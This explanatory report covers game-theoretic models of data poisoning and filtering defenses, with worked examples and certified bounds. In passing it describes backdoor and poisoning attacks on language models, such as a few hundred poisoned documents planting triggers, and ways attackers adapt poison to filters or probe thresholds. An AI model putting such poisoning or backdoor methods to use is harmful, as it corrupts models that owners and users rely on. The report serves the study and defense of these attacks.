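# Game-theoretic models of data poisoning and data sanitization

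## What are poisoning and sanitization, and why model them as a game?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Training a spam filter means adjusting a set of numerical parameters, w, until the model sorts labelled messages about as well as it can, so whoever supplies the messages has some influence over w. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training examples to harm or steer the trained model. A common countermeasure is *data sanitization*, or filtering, in which the model's owner removes suspicious examples before training. An attacker who knows that the owner filters the data will choose different poison, and the owner, expecting this, will change how they filter. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to work out what each side will end up doing.

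### How outsiders' examples get in

Often the attacker needs only a user account. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, cite product reviews, social media feedback and insurance claims, which companies continually collect from strangers. Changing examples a company already holds would require breaking into its systems, so their model lets the attacker add examples but not edit existing ones.

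The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists several real cases of poisoning, including two against systems that kept retraining on whatever data they received. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to shift Gmail's spam classifier so that later malicious mail would get past it. On VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, somebody submitted many near-copies of one family of ransomware, which caused the service to misclassify that family.

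Large language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison a model of any size they tested. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training text. Theorists usually measure the attacker's resources by the poison budget ε, the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. These results suggest that this ratio can make an attack on a very large dataset look harder than it is.

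Poisoning attacks have different goals. An *indiscriminate* attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an early example, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail, and a classifier trained on it began to reject legitimate mail. Poison Fountain, a project described in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026), has a similar aim. It asks website owners to feed faulty computer code to the programs that gather training text. A *targeted* attack changes the model's output on only a few chosen inputs. A *backdoor* attack makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a small patch in an image. Souly and colleagues planted such backdoors. So did Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,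 and their poisoned models behaved normally on ordinary inputs.

An owner who monitors accuracy will usually notice an indiscriminate attack, though perhaps only after paying to train the model, but a backdoor can leave ordinary accuracy unchanged. The basic game models mostly deal with indiscriminate attacks, where the attacker tries to raise a single quantity, test error, and the defender tries to lower it.

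### How a filter works

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) describe sanitization in a form that covers most filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. A rule scores each training example by how unusual it looks. The owner picks a threshold t and drops every example that scores above it, so a lower t makes the filter stricter. The examples that pass the filter make up the *feasible set* F. If C is the clean data and P the poison, the owner ends up with the parameters w that minimize the training loss on (C ∪ P) ∩ F.

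The scoring rule can be almost anything. Koh and colleagues tested five:

- the distance from an example to the average of its class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages;
- the loss on the example of a preliminary model, trained on all the data;
- the part of the example that lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary;
- the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour.

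For deep networks, owners often score the network's internal representation of an example instead of the raw example, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

All of this rests on the intuition that poison that looks like genuine data should not change the model very much. An attacker who wants to do damage therefore has to put the poison somewhere unusual, where a filter can find it.

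The term "data sanitization" comes from network security. Researchers usually trace it to a 2008 paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, *Casting out Demons*. *Casting out Demons* cleaned the traffic used to train intrusion detectors by training many small models, each on a few hours of traffic, and having them vote on every packet. The same group had published a workshop paper titled *Data Sanitization* a year earlier.

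### What a threshold costs

Suppose a courier firm predicts delivery times with a single number w, the average of its training records. It has ten genuine records, in minutes: 28, 29, 30, 30, 30, 31 and 32 for addresses in town, and 40, 40 and 40 for three villages. The average is 33. An attacker can add one record, so ε = 0.1. With no filter, a record of 1,000 minutes raises w to about 121.

So the firm scores each record by its distance from 30, a figure it took from older, trusted records, and drops any record further than t from 30. The attacker knows t and enters the time that pulls w furthest from 33.

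| Threshold t | Genuine records dropped | Attacker's best entry | Resulting w | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | none | 0 | 30.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | none | 20 | 31.82 | 1.18 |
| 2 | the three villages | 28 | 29.75 | 3.25 |

The loose filter at t = 30 keeps all the genuine data, but it also lets in a record of a delivery that took no time. A person would spot it, but automated filters exist because nobody can read through millions of records. At t = 2, the poison moves w by only a quarter of a minute, but the filter also discards the genuine village deliveries, so w would be 3 minutes off even without an attacker.

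The *poison effect*, E(r), is the damage from poison at distance r that survives the filter. The *clean-data cost*, Γ(t), is the damage from losing genuine examples. Ou (2020), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Defence Algorithms Against Data Poisoning Attack*, adds the two to get the defender's total loss. At t = 2, the total is 0.25 + 3 = 3.25. Lowering t reduces the largest r the attacker can use, and therefore E, but eventually raises Γ.

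Real filters have the same problem. In their workshop paper, Cretu and colleagues tested an intrusion detector called Payl, which caught none of the worm packets in their test traffic after training on uncleaned data. After training on cleaned data, it caught about 77%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 0.84% to 6.64%. They had warned that this might happen, because cleaning also removes rare but legitimate events.

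### Why a test against one attack misleads

The courier firm might test its loosest filter, t = 30, against the 1,000-minute entry and conclude that it is safe, because the filter catches the entry and w stays at 33. But somebody could then enter 0, which the firm has not tested.

A good deal of published work made roughly this mistake. Ou criticizes earlier evaluations for choosing the attack as if no filter existed, so the filter predictably found the poison. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing attacks they tried got past their filters, while attacks they designed around the filters raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. More tests of the same kind don't help much. As Steinhardt and colleagues note, the space of possible attacks is practically unlimited, so success against known attacks can't rule out failure against a new one.

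Researchers learned the same lesson about evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model rather than its training data. NIST reports that Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defenses by designing attacks specifically for them.

The opposite mistake is to fix the filter and let only the attacker adapt. Ou considers results like those of Koh and colleagues too pessimistic for this reason, since a real defender can move the threshold. The courier firm loses 3 minutes if it stays at t = 30 and 1.18 minutes if it moves to t = 10. Ou's objection seems right about thresholds, but it doesn't refute the result, because the same poison had to beat all five scoring rules, so switching rules would not have helped the defender.

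We therefore need to judge each side against the other's *best response*, the move that works best for a player given what the other does.

### The game in miniature

A game is *zero-sum* if one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The courier's problem is zero-sum if the attacker wants w to be as wrong as possible. A *pure strategy* is a single definite move, such as t = 10. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

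The courier game has an equilibrium in pure strategies: the firm sets t = 10 and the attacker enters 20. No other entry does more damage at that threshold. The firm gains nothing from a looser filter, and if it tightened the filter even slightly to catch the entry, it would lose all three villages. But this depends on the villages all being at exactly distance 10. In a large dataset, genuine examples usually thin out gradually, so a slightly stricter filter removes very few of them.

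So take a different case, again with invented numbers. The defender chooses between a loose and a strict filter, and the attacker between poison placed far from the genuine data and poison placed near it. If it survives, far poison adds 10 percentage points of test error and near poison adds 4. The loose filter removes nothing. The strict filter removes far poison but not near poison, and it costs 3 points in lost genuine examples whatever the attacker does. The defender's loss is then:

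| | Far poison | Near poison |
|---|---|---|
| **Loose filter** | 10 | 4 |
| **Strict filter** | 3 | 7 |

The attacker does best with far poison when the defender uses a loose filter. The defender then prefers the strict filter, so the attacker switches to near poison, and the defender goes back to the loose filter to save the 3 points. Because the best responses form a cycle, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

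Each side can instead use a *mixed strategy*, a probability distribution over moves. If the defender uses the strict filter with probability q, far poison causes an expected loss of 10(1 − q) + 3q = 10 − 7q, and near poison causes 4(1 − q) + 7q = 4 + 3q. Both losses equal 5.8 at q = 0.6, so the attacker does equally well with either poison. Similarly, if the attacker plays far poison with probability 0.3, the defender's expected loss is 5.8 with either filter. Neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so the two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium.

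Compare what each side can guarantee without mixing. The defender can hold the loss to 7 by always filtering strictly, and the attacker can be sure of causing at least 4 by always using near poison. In between, the outcome depends on who guesses better. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 says that in any zero-sum game with two players and finitely many moves, mixing closes this gap completely:

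min over the defender's mixtures of the attacker's best result = max over the attacker's mixtures of the defender's best result.

This common number, 5.8 here, is the *value of the game*, which is the expected loss when both sides play optimally. (A real threshold can take infinitely many settings, so the full threshold game needs a more general argument.) The value is an average, and with these mixtures there is a 12% chance that the filter is loose and the poison is far, which gives a loss of 10. An owner who trains one model once and could not survive a loss of 10 might sensibly prefer a guaranteed maximum loss of 7.

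So far neither player has seen the other's choice. In a *Stackelberg game*, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and responds. If the defender leads and must announce a specific filter, the strict one is better, and the loss is 7. If the defender announces only the probabilities, 60% strict and 40% loose, and keeps the actual draw secret, the attacker cannot raise the expected loss above 5.8. Keeping the draw secret therefore lowers the loss by 1.2 points. Hiding the probabilities too would not lower it further against an attacker who plays optimally.

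All of these results assume that the players have opposed interests. In a *general-sum* game, a gain for one side need not be an equal loss for the other. A backdoor attack is a natural example. The attacker that Souly and colleagues describe wants the model to keep its normal abilities when the trigger is absent, so that nobody looks for the backdoor, and the owner wants those abilities too. Each player therefore needs a separate table of losses, and the minimax theorem no longer applies.

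## Who moves first, and what does each side want?

Game theorists order moves by who knows what, so the leader in a Stackelberg game is the player whose choice the other learns before choosing. In the courier example, the attacker knew the firm's threshold t when choosing the false record, but the firm had to set t without knowing the record. If the attacker knows the filtering rule in advance, the defender is the leader, even though the filter runs only after the record arrives.

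In the game that Steinhardt and colleagues describe, the attacker adds poison to the clean data, and the defender then filters the data and trains a model. The defender moves last, but they assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean data. The attacker can therefore work out what the filter will do before adding any poison, so in effect the defender has committed first. Not everyone accepts that the attacker knows this much, and researchers have formalized the game in three different ways.

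### Three ways to write the game

If the defender leads, the problem is:

min over F of [ max over P of Loss(w) ], where w minimizes the training loss on (C ∪ P) ∩ F

Loss(w) is the model's error on new data, and P contains ε|C| examples. The attacker knows F and picks the P that maximizes Loss(w). The defender picks the F that makes this maximum loss as small as possible. The courier firm did this when it compared three thresholds, each against the attacker's best entry for that threshold.

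Some defenders almost have to move first. *Game of Coding for Vector-Valued Computations* (Akbari Nodehi, Moradi and colleagues, 2026) considers a program on a blockchain that pays outside computers to do machine-learning calculations. The program receives two reports of the same result, one of them from an attacker. If the reports are within a threshold t of each other, it accepts them and averages them. Since the program's code is public, the attacker can read t before sending a report. The reports are computed results rather than training examples, but a defender who publishes a data filter also moves first.

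If the attacker leads, the filter usually disappears from the problem:

max over P of Loss(w), where w minimizes the training loss on C ∪ P

Liu and Chawla set up a game of this kind in 2009, for a linear classifier and an attacker that could alter the whole training set. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) lets the attacker only add examples, up to the budget ε. The attacker can't observe Loss(w) directly, so it uses the error on a held-out validation set. Choosing the poison is hard because it affects this error only through w, which changes whenever the owner retrains. The paper's algorithm estimates that indirect effect and adjusts the poison accordingly.

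Calling the learner a follower here is a little odd, because a follower who had seen the leader's move would delete the poison. This learner trains on the poison without recognizing it, so the model describes an unsuspecting owner. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) make a related complaint about spam models in which the sender leads. Such a sender would have to disclose how future mail will differ before the learner commits to a filter, which isn't how adversaries behave. Lu and colleagues themselves consider either order realistic, depending on whether the defender is aware of poisoning.

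In the third version, both sides choose at once. Ou and Samavi (2019), in *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, let the attacker choose distances for the poison while the defender chooses t. If all the poison goes at one distance r, the defender's loss is:

U(r, t) = E(r) + Γ(t) if r ≤ t, and Γ(t) alone if r > t

Each side may randomize, so the defender looks for the distribution over t that minimizes the expected value of U against the attacker's best reply. (Such games rarely settle on a single threshold, as a later section explains.)

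Ou defends the simultaneous model by arguing that the defender can't infer the attacker's choice from contaminated data and the attacker can't foresee t. The first claim seems right, since a defender who could tell where the poison was would not need a threshold. The second assumes that the rule stays secret, so it fails if the defender publishes the rule or an insider leaks it. Steinhardt and colleagues instead assume that the attacker knows the rule, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except a key.

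Lu and colleagues tested reversing the leader and the follower in their own attack. They poisoned models that recognize handwritten digits, with ε at 3%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, a standard design for images, fell by 1.11 percentage points when the attacker led and by 0.47 when the defender led. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, the order mattered much less (2.79 points against 2.56). Neither case included a filter, so these figures compare two ways of computing poison and don't show whether an owner should publish a threshold.

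### When the order matters

In a zero-sum game, the dispute between the first and third versions matters less than it might seem. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that the Nash and Stackelberg solutions are the same in finite two-player zero-sum games. This assumes that the leader can commit to a mixed strategy and that the follower sees only the probabilities. That is why, in the earlier game with a loose and a strict filter, publishing the 60/40 mixture left the defender no worse off as long as the draw stayed secret.

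Brückner and Scheffer spell out when a learner can safely play a Nash strategy. They study senders who adapt their mail to a spam filter that is already trained, but their conditions apply to poisoning too:

- The attacker is rational and also plays a Nash strategy.
- The game has only one equilibrium, because strategies taken from two different equilibria can combine badly.
- The attacker has no information about the model that the learner has committed to before producing the data.

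If any of these fails, the learner loses the guarantee that the Nash strategy is optimal.

For zero-sum games, the first two conditions are stricter than necessary. The defender's equilibrium mixture caps the expected loss whatever the attacker does, and Korzhyk and colleagues point out that players can combine strategies from different equilibria without harm. The third condition still matters, and it fails when the attacker can probe the system. With a few spare accounts, an attacker could locate the threshold by submitting records at various distances and watching which ones affect the model's output.

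Suppose the defender in the loose/strict game draws a filter once from the 60/40 mixture and keeps it. If the attacker discovers which filter was drawn, they use near poison against the strict filter, for a defender loss of 7, and far poison against the loose filter, for a loss of 10. The defender's expected loss is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10 = 8.2, which is worse than the loss of 7 from announcing the strict filter without randomizing.

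In a general-sum game, leading can be a real advantage. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, because committing to the Nash mixture is always an option. (This assumes that a follower who is indifferent between two replies picks the one the leader prefers, which the leader can usually arrange by adjusting the mixture slightly.)

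In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2026) study vehicles that jointly train a detector of false safety messages. The attacker alters genuine training messages to resemble false ones but keeps their "genuine" label, so the detector learns to let similar false messages through. The defender can relabel or remove suspicious messages. Both sides decide at the same time whether to act. The attacker maximizes the attack's success rate minus the cost of attacking, while the defender minimizes the success rate plus the cost of defending.

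Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 60% of the time without the defense and 10% with it, attacking costs 0.2, and defending costs 0.1. By the formulas of Sagduyu and colleagues, the attacker then attacks with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, the defender defends with probability (0.6 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.8, and the defender's expected loss is 0.12. They solve only the simultaneous game, but with the same payoffs the defender would do better to move first. If the defender visibly commits to defending slightly more than 80% of the time, the attacker does better not to attack, and the loss falls to just over 0.08, the cost of the defense itself. Announcing that the defense is always on would also lower the loss, to 0.1. Either commitment deters the attacker only if the attacker sees it and believes it.

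### Is lost data the attacker's gain?

Ou treats the defender's loss, E + Γ, as the attacker's gain. The poison effect E belongs in both, at least if the attacker wants a bad model. It is less obvious that the attacker gains from Γ, the term for genuine examples that the defender's own filter removes. Ou therefore explicitly assumes that all damage done by the filter benefits the attacker, and argues that a model with fewer genuine examples depends more on the poison that survives.

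If both sides care only about test error, the assumption is true by definition, because neither cares why the model got worse. But Ou also lets owners measure Γ in other ways, for example by adding a penalty of 0.2 points of error for every 1% of genuine data they remove. An attacker has no obvious reason to care about that penalty.

Ou's argument also suggests that adding E and Γ is a simplification. In the courier example, one false record is one in eleven of the records kept at t = 10 but one in eight at t = 2, because the stricter filter discards the villages. The same poison therefore has more weight under a stricter filter, but E(r) depends only on where the poison is.

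Suppose the sum is right but the attacker doesn't care about Γ. The game is then general-sum, but this changes little. For any given t, Γ(t) is the same wherever the attacker puts the poison, so including it in the attacker's payoff doesn't change which r is best. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) use this argument in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* for a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users. False alarms harm only the defender, so the game isn't zero-sum, but both players' best responses are the same as in a zero-sum game.

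The threshold game therefore has the same Nash equilibria whether or not the attacker values the lost data. The defender's best commitment is also the same, because the attacker would respond to each threshold, or mixture of thresholds, in the same way.

Dritsoula and colleagues warn that their payoffs don't fit every case. Their attacker keeps the reward even when caught, which is wrong for a spam filter because a spammer gains nothing from a blocked message. The threshold game doesn't have this problem because filtered poison adds nothing to either side's payoff.

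The argument does fail if the attacker leads. Consider a version of the loose/strict game in which the defender loses 5 points instead of 3 by using the strict filter, and sees where the poison is before choosing a filter. Against far poison, the defender picks the strict filter and loses 5, all of it from discarded genuine data. Against near poison, the defender picks the loose filter and loses 4. An attacker who counts the lost data as a gain prefers far poison, only because it makes the defender pick the strict filter. An attacker who counts only the damage from surviving poison gains nothing from far poison, and so prefers near poison.

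It also fails if the attacker can influence how much good data the defender loses. In the blockchain program, for example, an attacker can send a report that is slightly too far from the honest one, and the program will then reject both and produce no result. This is a success for an attacker who wants to shut the system down. But many such systems pay only for accepted reports, so an attacker whose report is rejected loses both the fee and any influence on the result. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues model attackers who want their reports accepted. Filters fitted to poisoned data raise the same difficulty, because the poison can affect which genuine examples they remove.

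### An attacker with one target

The zero-sum assumption is harder to justify when the attacker cares about only some of the model's predictions. Suppose one rival wants the courier firm to quote impossibly short delivery times for the villages, and another wants it to quote overly long times for the town. The firm still uses a single number w for everyone. The true averages are 40 minutes for the villages and 30 for the town, and each rival can enter one false record.

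| Threshold t | Village rival enters | Village times too short by | Town rival enters | Town times too long by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 10.00 | 60 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 20 | 8.18 | 40 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 28 | 10.25 | 32 | 0.25 |

Losing genuine data can help or hurt an attacker, depending on the attacker's target. If the firm tightens its filter from t = 10 to t = 2, it discards the genuine village records. Against the village rival, the firm's error rises from 1.18 to 3.25 minutes and the rival's gain rises by the same 2.07 minutes, so Ou's assumption holds for this attacker. Against the town rival, the firm's error rises from 0.64 to 2.75, but the rival's gain falls from 3.64 to 0.25 because the village records were helping to keep w too high for the town. Both the firm and the town rival are worse off, which can't happen in a zero-sum game.

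A firm that assumes a zero-sum game will also predict the wrong attack. At t = 10 it expects an entry of 20, but the town rival enters 40. The firm's error in w still can't exceed 1.18 at t = 10, whatever the attacker wants, because the zero-sum calculation finds the worst entry for the firm. But the firm may overestimate the threat and give up more genuine data than it needs to. Brückner and Scheffer object to zero-sum models for this reason. A fraudster wants to profit from stolen account details, not to maximize an email provider's filtering errors, so a provider that assumes a zero-sum game will often be too pessimistic.

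That reassurance covers only the loss the defender chose to measure. Koh and colleagues, who model poisoning as a zero-sum game over test error, give the example of an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to label every page from one website as real. If that site makes up a tiny share of the test data, the attack can succeed completely while average error barely changes. A guarantee about average error would still be correct but almost useless against this attack.

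The defender could measure error on the target instead, which would make the two sides' interests opposed again. But the attacker picks the target, and Koh and colleagues point out that the defender may not know what it is. Ou concedes that the game may not be zero-sum if the defender has to guess the attacker's objective, and leaves that case out. This report later covers models that give the defender a range of possible attackers.

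### Changing the learner instead of the filter

All the defenders so far decide which examples to keep, but a defender can also keep the data and change how the model learns from them. Zhang and Zhu apply this idea to a network of computers in *A game-theoretic defense against data poisoning attacks in distributed support vector machines* (2017) and a longer paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Design Secure and Resilient Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2018). A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as it can. In the distributed version, each computer trains on its own data and exchanges results with its neighbors until they all agree on w. The attacker controls some of the computers and can shift the examples stored there, within a limit on the total size of the changes.

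In the 2018 paper, the learner doesn't try to find the altered examples. It solves:

min over w of max over the alterations of [ training objective(w, altered data) − attacker's cost ]

The training objective combines the width of the margin with the errors on the training data. The attacker's cost grows with the number of values changed, and it makes the original game general-sum because the learner doesn't gain what the attacker loses. Zhang and Zhu then reason as Dritsoula and colleagues do, with the roles reversed. The cost doesn't depend on w, so the learner can treat it as a constant, and the game is equivalent to the zero-sum problem above. In their experiments, networks with fewer computers and more connections per computer were more secure. The two kinds of defense are compatible, and the 2017 version combines the game with what its abstract calls a "rejection method".

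One weakness of this formulation is that its attacker tries to raise the training objective, whereas a real attacker wants errors on new data. Lu and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, in which the attacker maximizes the same training loss that the learner minimizes. The attacker can then raise that loss with poison that the model fails to fit, even if the poison has no effect on later predictions. Against their convolutional network, this attack raised accuracy by 0.42 points, while an attack aimed at validation error lowered it by 1.11. A learner that prepares for an attacker who maximizes training loss may therefore be preparing for a weak one. This is probably less of a problem for linear classifiers like those of Zhang and Zhu, since an older attack built on the same shortcut lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 2.55 points in the same study.

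## How much damage can an attacker do against a fixed, published filter?

Take a model that is even simpler than the courier firm's: a single number w, the average of n clean points centred on 0. An attacker adds εn more points, all at distance r and all on the same side. The clean points add up to 0 and the poison adds up to εnr, so:

w = εnr / (n + εn) = εr / (1 + ε)

With ε = 0.03 and r = 10, the poison shifts w by about 0.29. The shift grows in proportion to r, but a filter at threshold t removes everything beyond t, so the attacker's best response to a published threshold is to put all the poison at r = t. The defender therefore knows before any attack that w can't move by more than εt / (1 + ε).

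The calculation works because the filter is *fixed*. Its rule doesn't depend on the data it cleans, so the attacker can respond to the threshold but can't change it.

A classifier with thousands of parameters is harder to analyse because the boundary of the feasible set F has infinitely many points, and the worst place for the poison depends on how all of w responds. In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues found a way to compute a single bound on the damage from any possible attack, and to construct an attack that comes close to it.

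### Filters that know the true centres

They studied classifiers with two classes and combined two of the scoring rules listed earlier. Let μ₁ be the average of the genuine examples in class 1, and μ₂ the average in class 2. For an example x with the label "class 1", the filters are:

- **Sphere:** keep x if ‖x − μ₁‖ ≤ t
- **Slab:** keep x if |(x − μ₁) · (μ₁ − μ₂)| ≤ t′

An example has to pass both filters. The slab filter matters because an example that moves along the line between the two class centres starts to resemble the other class. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the filters with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which discards roughly 30% of the genuine examples.

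A real defender doesn't know the true centres and has to estimate them. Steinhardt and colleagues call a defender who does know them an oracle, and treat it as a best case. An attack that gets past an oracle is therefore a concern for ordinary defenders too.

### From test error to something computable

The defender wants to know the largest test loss that any poison set P could cause. The defender can't compute this directly, because that would require retraining the model for every possible P. Steinhardt and colleagues replace this with an easier problem in three steps. Below, ℓ(w; x) is the loss on one labelled example, and L(w; S) is the total loss on a set S.

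1. They replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, L(w; C)/n. The two are close unless the model overfits. If the owner limits the size of w, the difference shrinks roughly as 1/√n.
2. They add the loss on the poison that survives the filter. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total, and the result is still a valid upper bound.
3. They assume that the defender trains on all the clean data plus the surviving poison. In reality the filter removes some clean data as well.

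After these steps, the learner minimizes exactly the quantity that the attacker maximizes, which makes the game zero-sum. Its value is what they call the minimax loss:

M = max over P inside F of [ min over w of L(w; C ∪ P)/n ]

Because the first and third steps are approximations, M is only an approximate upper bound on the damage.

M is still hard to compute, since the learner responds to the whole of P. So they reverse the order of moves. Suppose the learner had to fix w first and the attacker could see it. Moving second never hurts the attacker, so this version gives a loss at least as high as M. It is also much simpler. With w fixed, each poisoned example just adds its own loss to the total, so the attacker does best by finding the single worst example in F and repeating it εn times. The loss is then:

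U(w) = L(w; C)/n + ε × (the largest ℓ(w; x) for any x in F)

Every w gives a valid bound, M ≤ U(w), and the defender wants the w that makes the bound lowest. (Nobody deploys this w. The real model still trains on the poisoned data, and this w only serves to calculate the bound.)

### One algorithm for the bound and the attack

To minimize U, the algorithm starts from w = 0 and repeats the following εn times:

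1. Find the example in F with the highest loss under the current w, and add it to the attack.
2. Calculate U(w), and keep the lowest value so far, U*.
3. Move w a little in the direction that reduces the clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new example.

At the end, U* is the certificate, and the εn collected examples form a candidate attack P. For a support vector machine, standard optimization software can do the first step by searching for the worst example in each class within the sphere and slab limits.

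Training a model on C ∪ P shows how much loss this attack achieves. No attack can achieve more than M, so M lies between that loss and U*. If that loss is close to U*, the bound is tight and the attack is nearly the best possible, as measured by M.

A standard idea from online learning shows how close they must be. An online learner chooses a w in each round and then discovers that round's loss function. Its *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single w in hindsight. Here, the loss function in round k is L(w; C)/n + ε × ℓ(w; x_k), where x_k is the example added in that round. The proof compares the two parts of the regret:

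- Since x_k is the worst example for the current w, the learner's loss in each round is U(w), which is never below U*. Its average loss is therefore at least U*.
- The best single w in hindsight minimizes the clean loss plus ε times the average loss on all the x_k. There are εn of these examples, so each gets a weight of ε/(εn) = 1/n, the same weight as a clean example. This is simply training on C ∪ P, so the average loss in hindsight is the loss that the attack achieves.

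Subtracting the second from the first gives:

U* − (loss achieved by the attack) ≤ regret / εn

The gap between the certificate and the attack is at most the average regret. If the loss is convex, meaning that it has no false minima in which training could get stuck, the average regret falls at least as fast as 1/√(εn) with a suitable step size. Quadrupling the number of poisoned examples then halves this bound on the gap. Reversing the order of moves therefore makes almost no difference on a large dataset, much as in von Neumann's theorem, with an attack spread over many points acting as the mixed strategy.

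These results concern M, which can be far from the real damage. Suppose that in the one-number model the loss is the squared distance from w, the clean points have a variance of 1, and ε = 0.03 and t = 10 as before. The algorithm first puts poison at, say, 10, which moves w up. The worst point is then −10, so the next poison goes there and moves w back down. The attack ends up evenly split between the two sides, and U* is 1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4. But evenly split poison leaves w at 0 and does no harm. The most damaging attack puts all the poison on one side, and it raises the clean loss only from 1 to about 1.08.

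The error comes from the second step, which counts the model's loss on the poison itself as damage. Steinhardt and colleagues note that this is fairly accurate only if the model fits the poison well. The averaging model can't fit points at both 10 and −10. Their image classifiers did fit the poison almost perfectly, except when there was very little poison.

### What happened on real data

Steinhardt and colleagues trained support vector machines on several datasets, with the oracle version of both filters in place:

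| Dataset | Genuine training examples | Features per example | Poison budget ε | Error without poison | Highest error under attack | Certified bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten 1s and 7s) | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish (photos of dogs and fish) | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 10% |
| IMDB (positive and negative reviews) | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% | loose |

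According to the certificates for the two image datasets, even an attacker who adds nearly one example for every three genuine ones can't push the error above 7% on one dataset or 10% on the other, provided that the approximations hold. (The algorithm bounds the average loss rather than the error rate, but this loss is at least 1 on every mistake, so the same bound applies to the error rate.) Two older attacks, one that flips labels and one that moves the poison by gradient descent, did less damage than the new one. On MNIST-1-7, the new attack put most of its poison very near a single point on the boundary of F, as the one-number model suggests.

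On the IMDB dataset, by contrast, about 750 fake reviews among 25,000 nearly doubled the error, even though the filter knew the true centres. To get a bound, Steinhardt and colleagues had to let the attacker use fractional word counts, which real reviews can't contain. They then rounded the result to get an attack that somebody could actually write. This left a large gap between the bound and the attack, so the certificate was of little use, but the attack alone is enough to show that the filter fails.

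The same two filters worked better on the images of 1s and 7s than on IMDB because the images form well-separated groups. A poisoned image has to lie far from its class to do harm, so the slab removes it. In IMDB, most of the 89,527 features are words that have little to do with whether a review is positive. They make F bigger without moving the two classes further apart, which leaves plenty of room in F for harmful examples.

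Even the good results depend on the filter having the right centres. They get much worse if the filter estimates those centres from poisoned data, as the next section explains.

### The cost that the certificate leaves out

In the third step, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the filter removes no genuine data, which they consider harmless as long as the filter isn't too aggressive. Their certificate therefore covers the poison effect E but not the clean-data cost Γ.

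For the courier firm, the filter at t = 2 discards the three village records, and the real error under attack is 3.25 minutes. If we keep the villages in the average, as the third step does, the same attack seems to cause an error of only 0.45 minutes. The calculation gives 1.18 minutes for t = 10 and 3.00 for t = 30, so t = 2 looks like the best of the three thresholds when it is actually the worst. In general, a smaller F gives the attacker fewer options and so can never raise U(w), which means that a defender who chose t by the certificate alone would always pick the strictest filter available.

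In the 2020 thesis, Ou also counted the harm from losing genuine data and came to a different conclusion about MNIST-1-7. The owner in these experiments computes the class centres from a small clean dataset and then screens new data with a sphere filter. The attacker controls 20% of the training data. On a sample of MNIST-1-7, the filter stopped the attack only when it was strict enough to reject over half of the new genuine examples. Ou subtracted 0.2 points for each 1% of genuine data lost, which made the penalty more than 10 points, and judged that the protection wasn't worth it. On Spambase, a collection of emails, stricter filtering didn't help. The owner had little clean data, so rejecting many genuine emails raised the poison's share of what was left.

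This result and the 2017 result partly measure different things, although Ou calls them contradictory. Accuracy on MNIST-1-7 held up under the strict filter, so losing half the new data seems to have done little harm to the model. Most of the measured damage comes from the penalty, and an owner who cares only about accuracy could reasonably set it lower. Ou also used the sphere without the slab, which probably made the attack easier.

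Ou's results don't show that fixed filters fail in general, because one of the other filters in the thesis made the attack almost harmless while rejecting only 9% of the genuine emails and 0.6% of the genuine digits. That filter scores each example by its loss under a model trained on the clean data.

Steinhardt and colleagues note two other limits of their 2017 method. First, it needs the clean data, which the owner of a deployed system usually can't separate from the poison, so they recommend using it to compare filters at the design stage. Second, it requires a convex loss. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and an attacker might use poison to steer their training into a bad local minimum that the bound doesn't cover.

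### Certificates since 2017

Later researchers have mostly dropped the filter and certified the training process itself. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates, at every training step, a region containing all the parameters w that any allowed poison could have produced. If every w in the final region classifies a test example correctly, no allowed poison can change that prediction. The method doesn't require a convex loss, so it works for neural networks. But each step overestimates the region slightly and the excess builds up, so the method can fail to certify a model that is safe.

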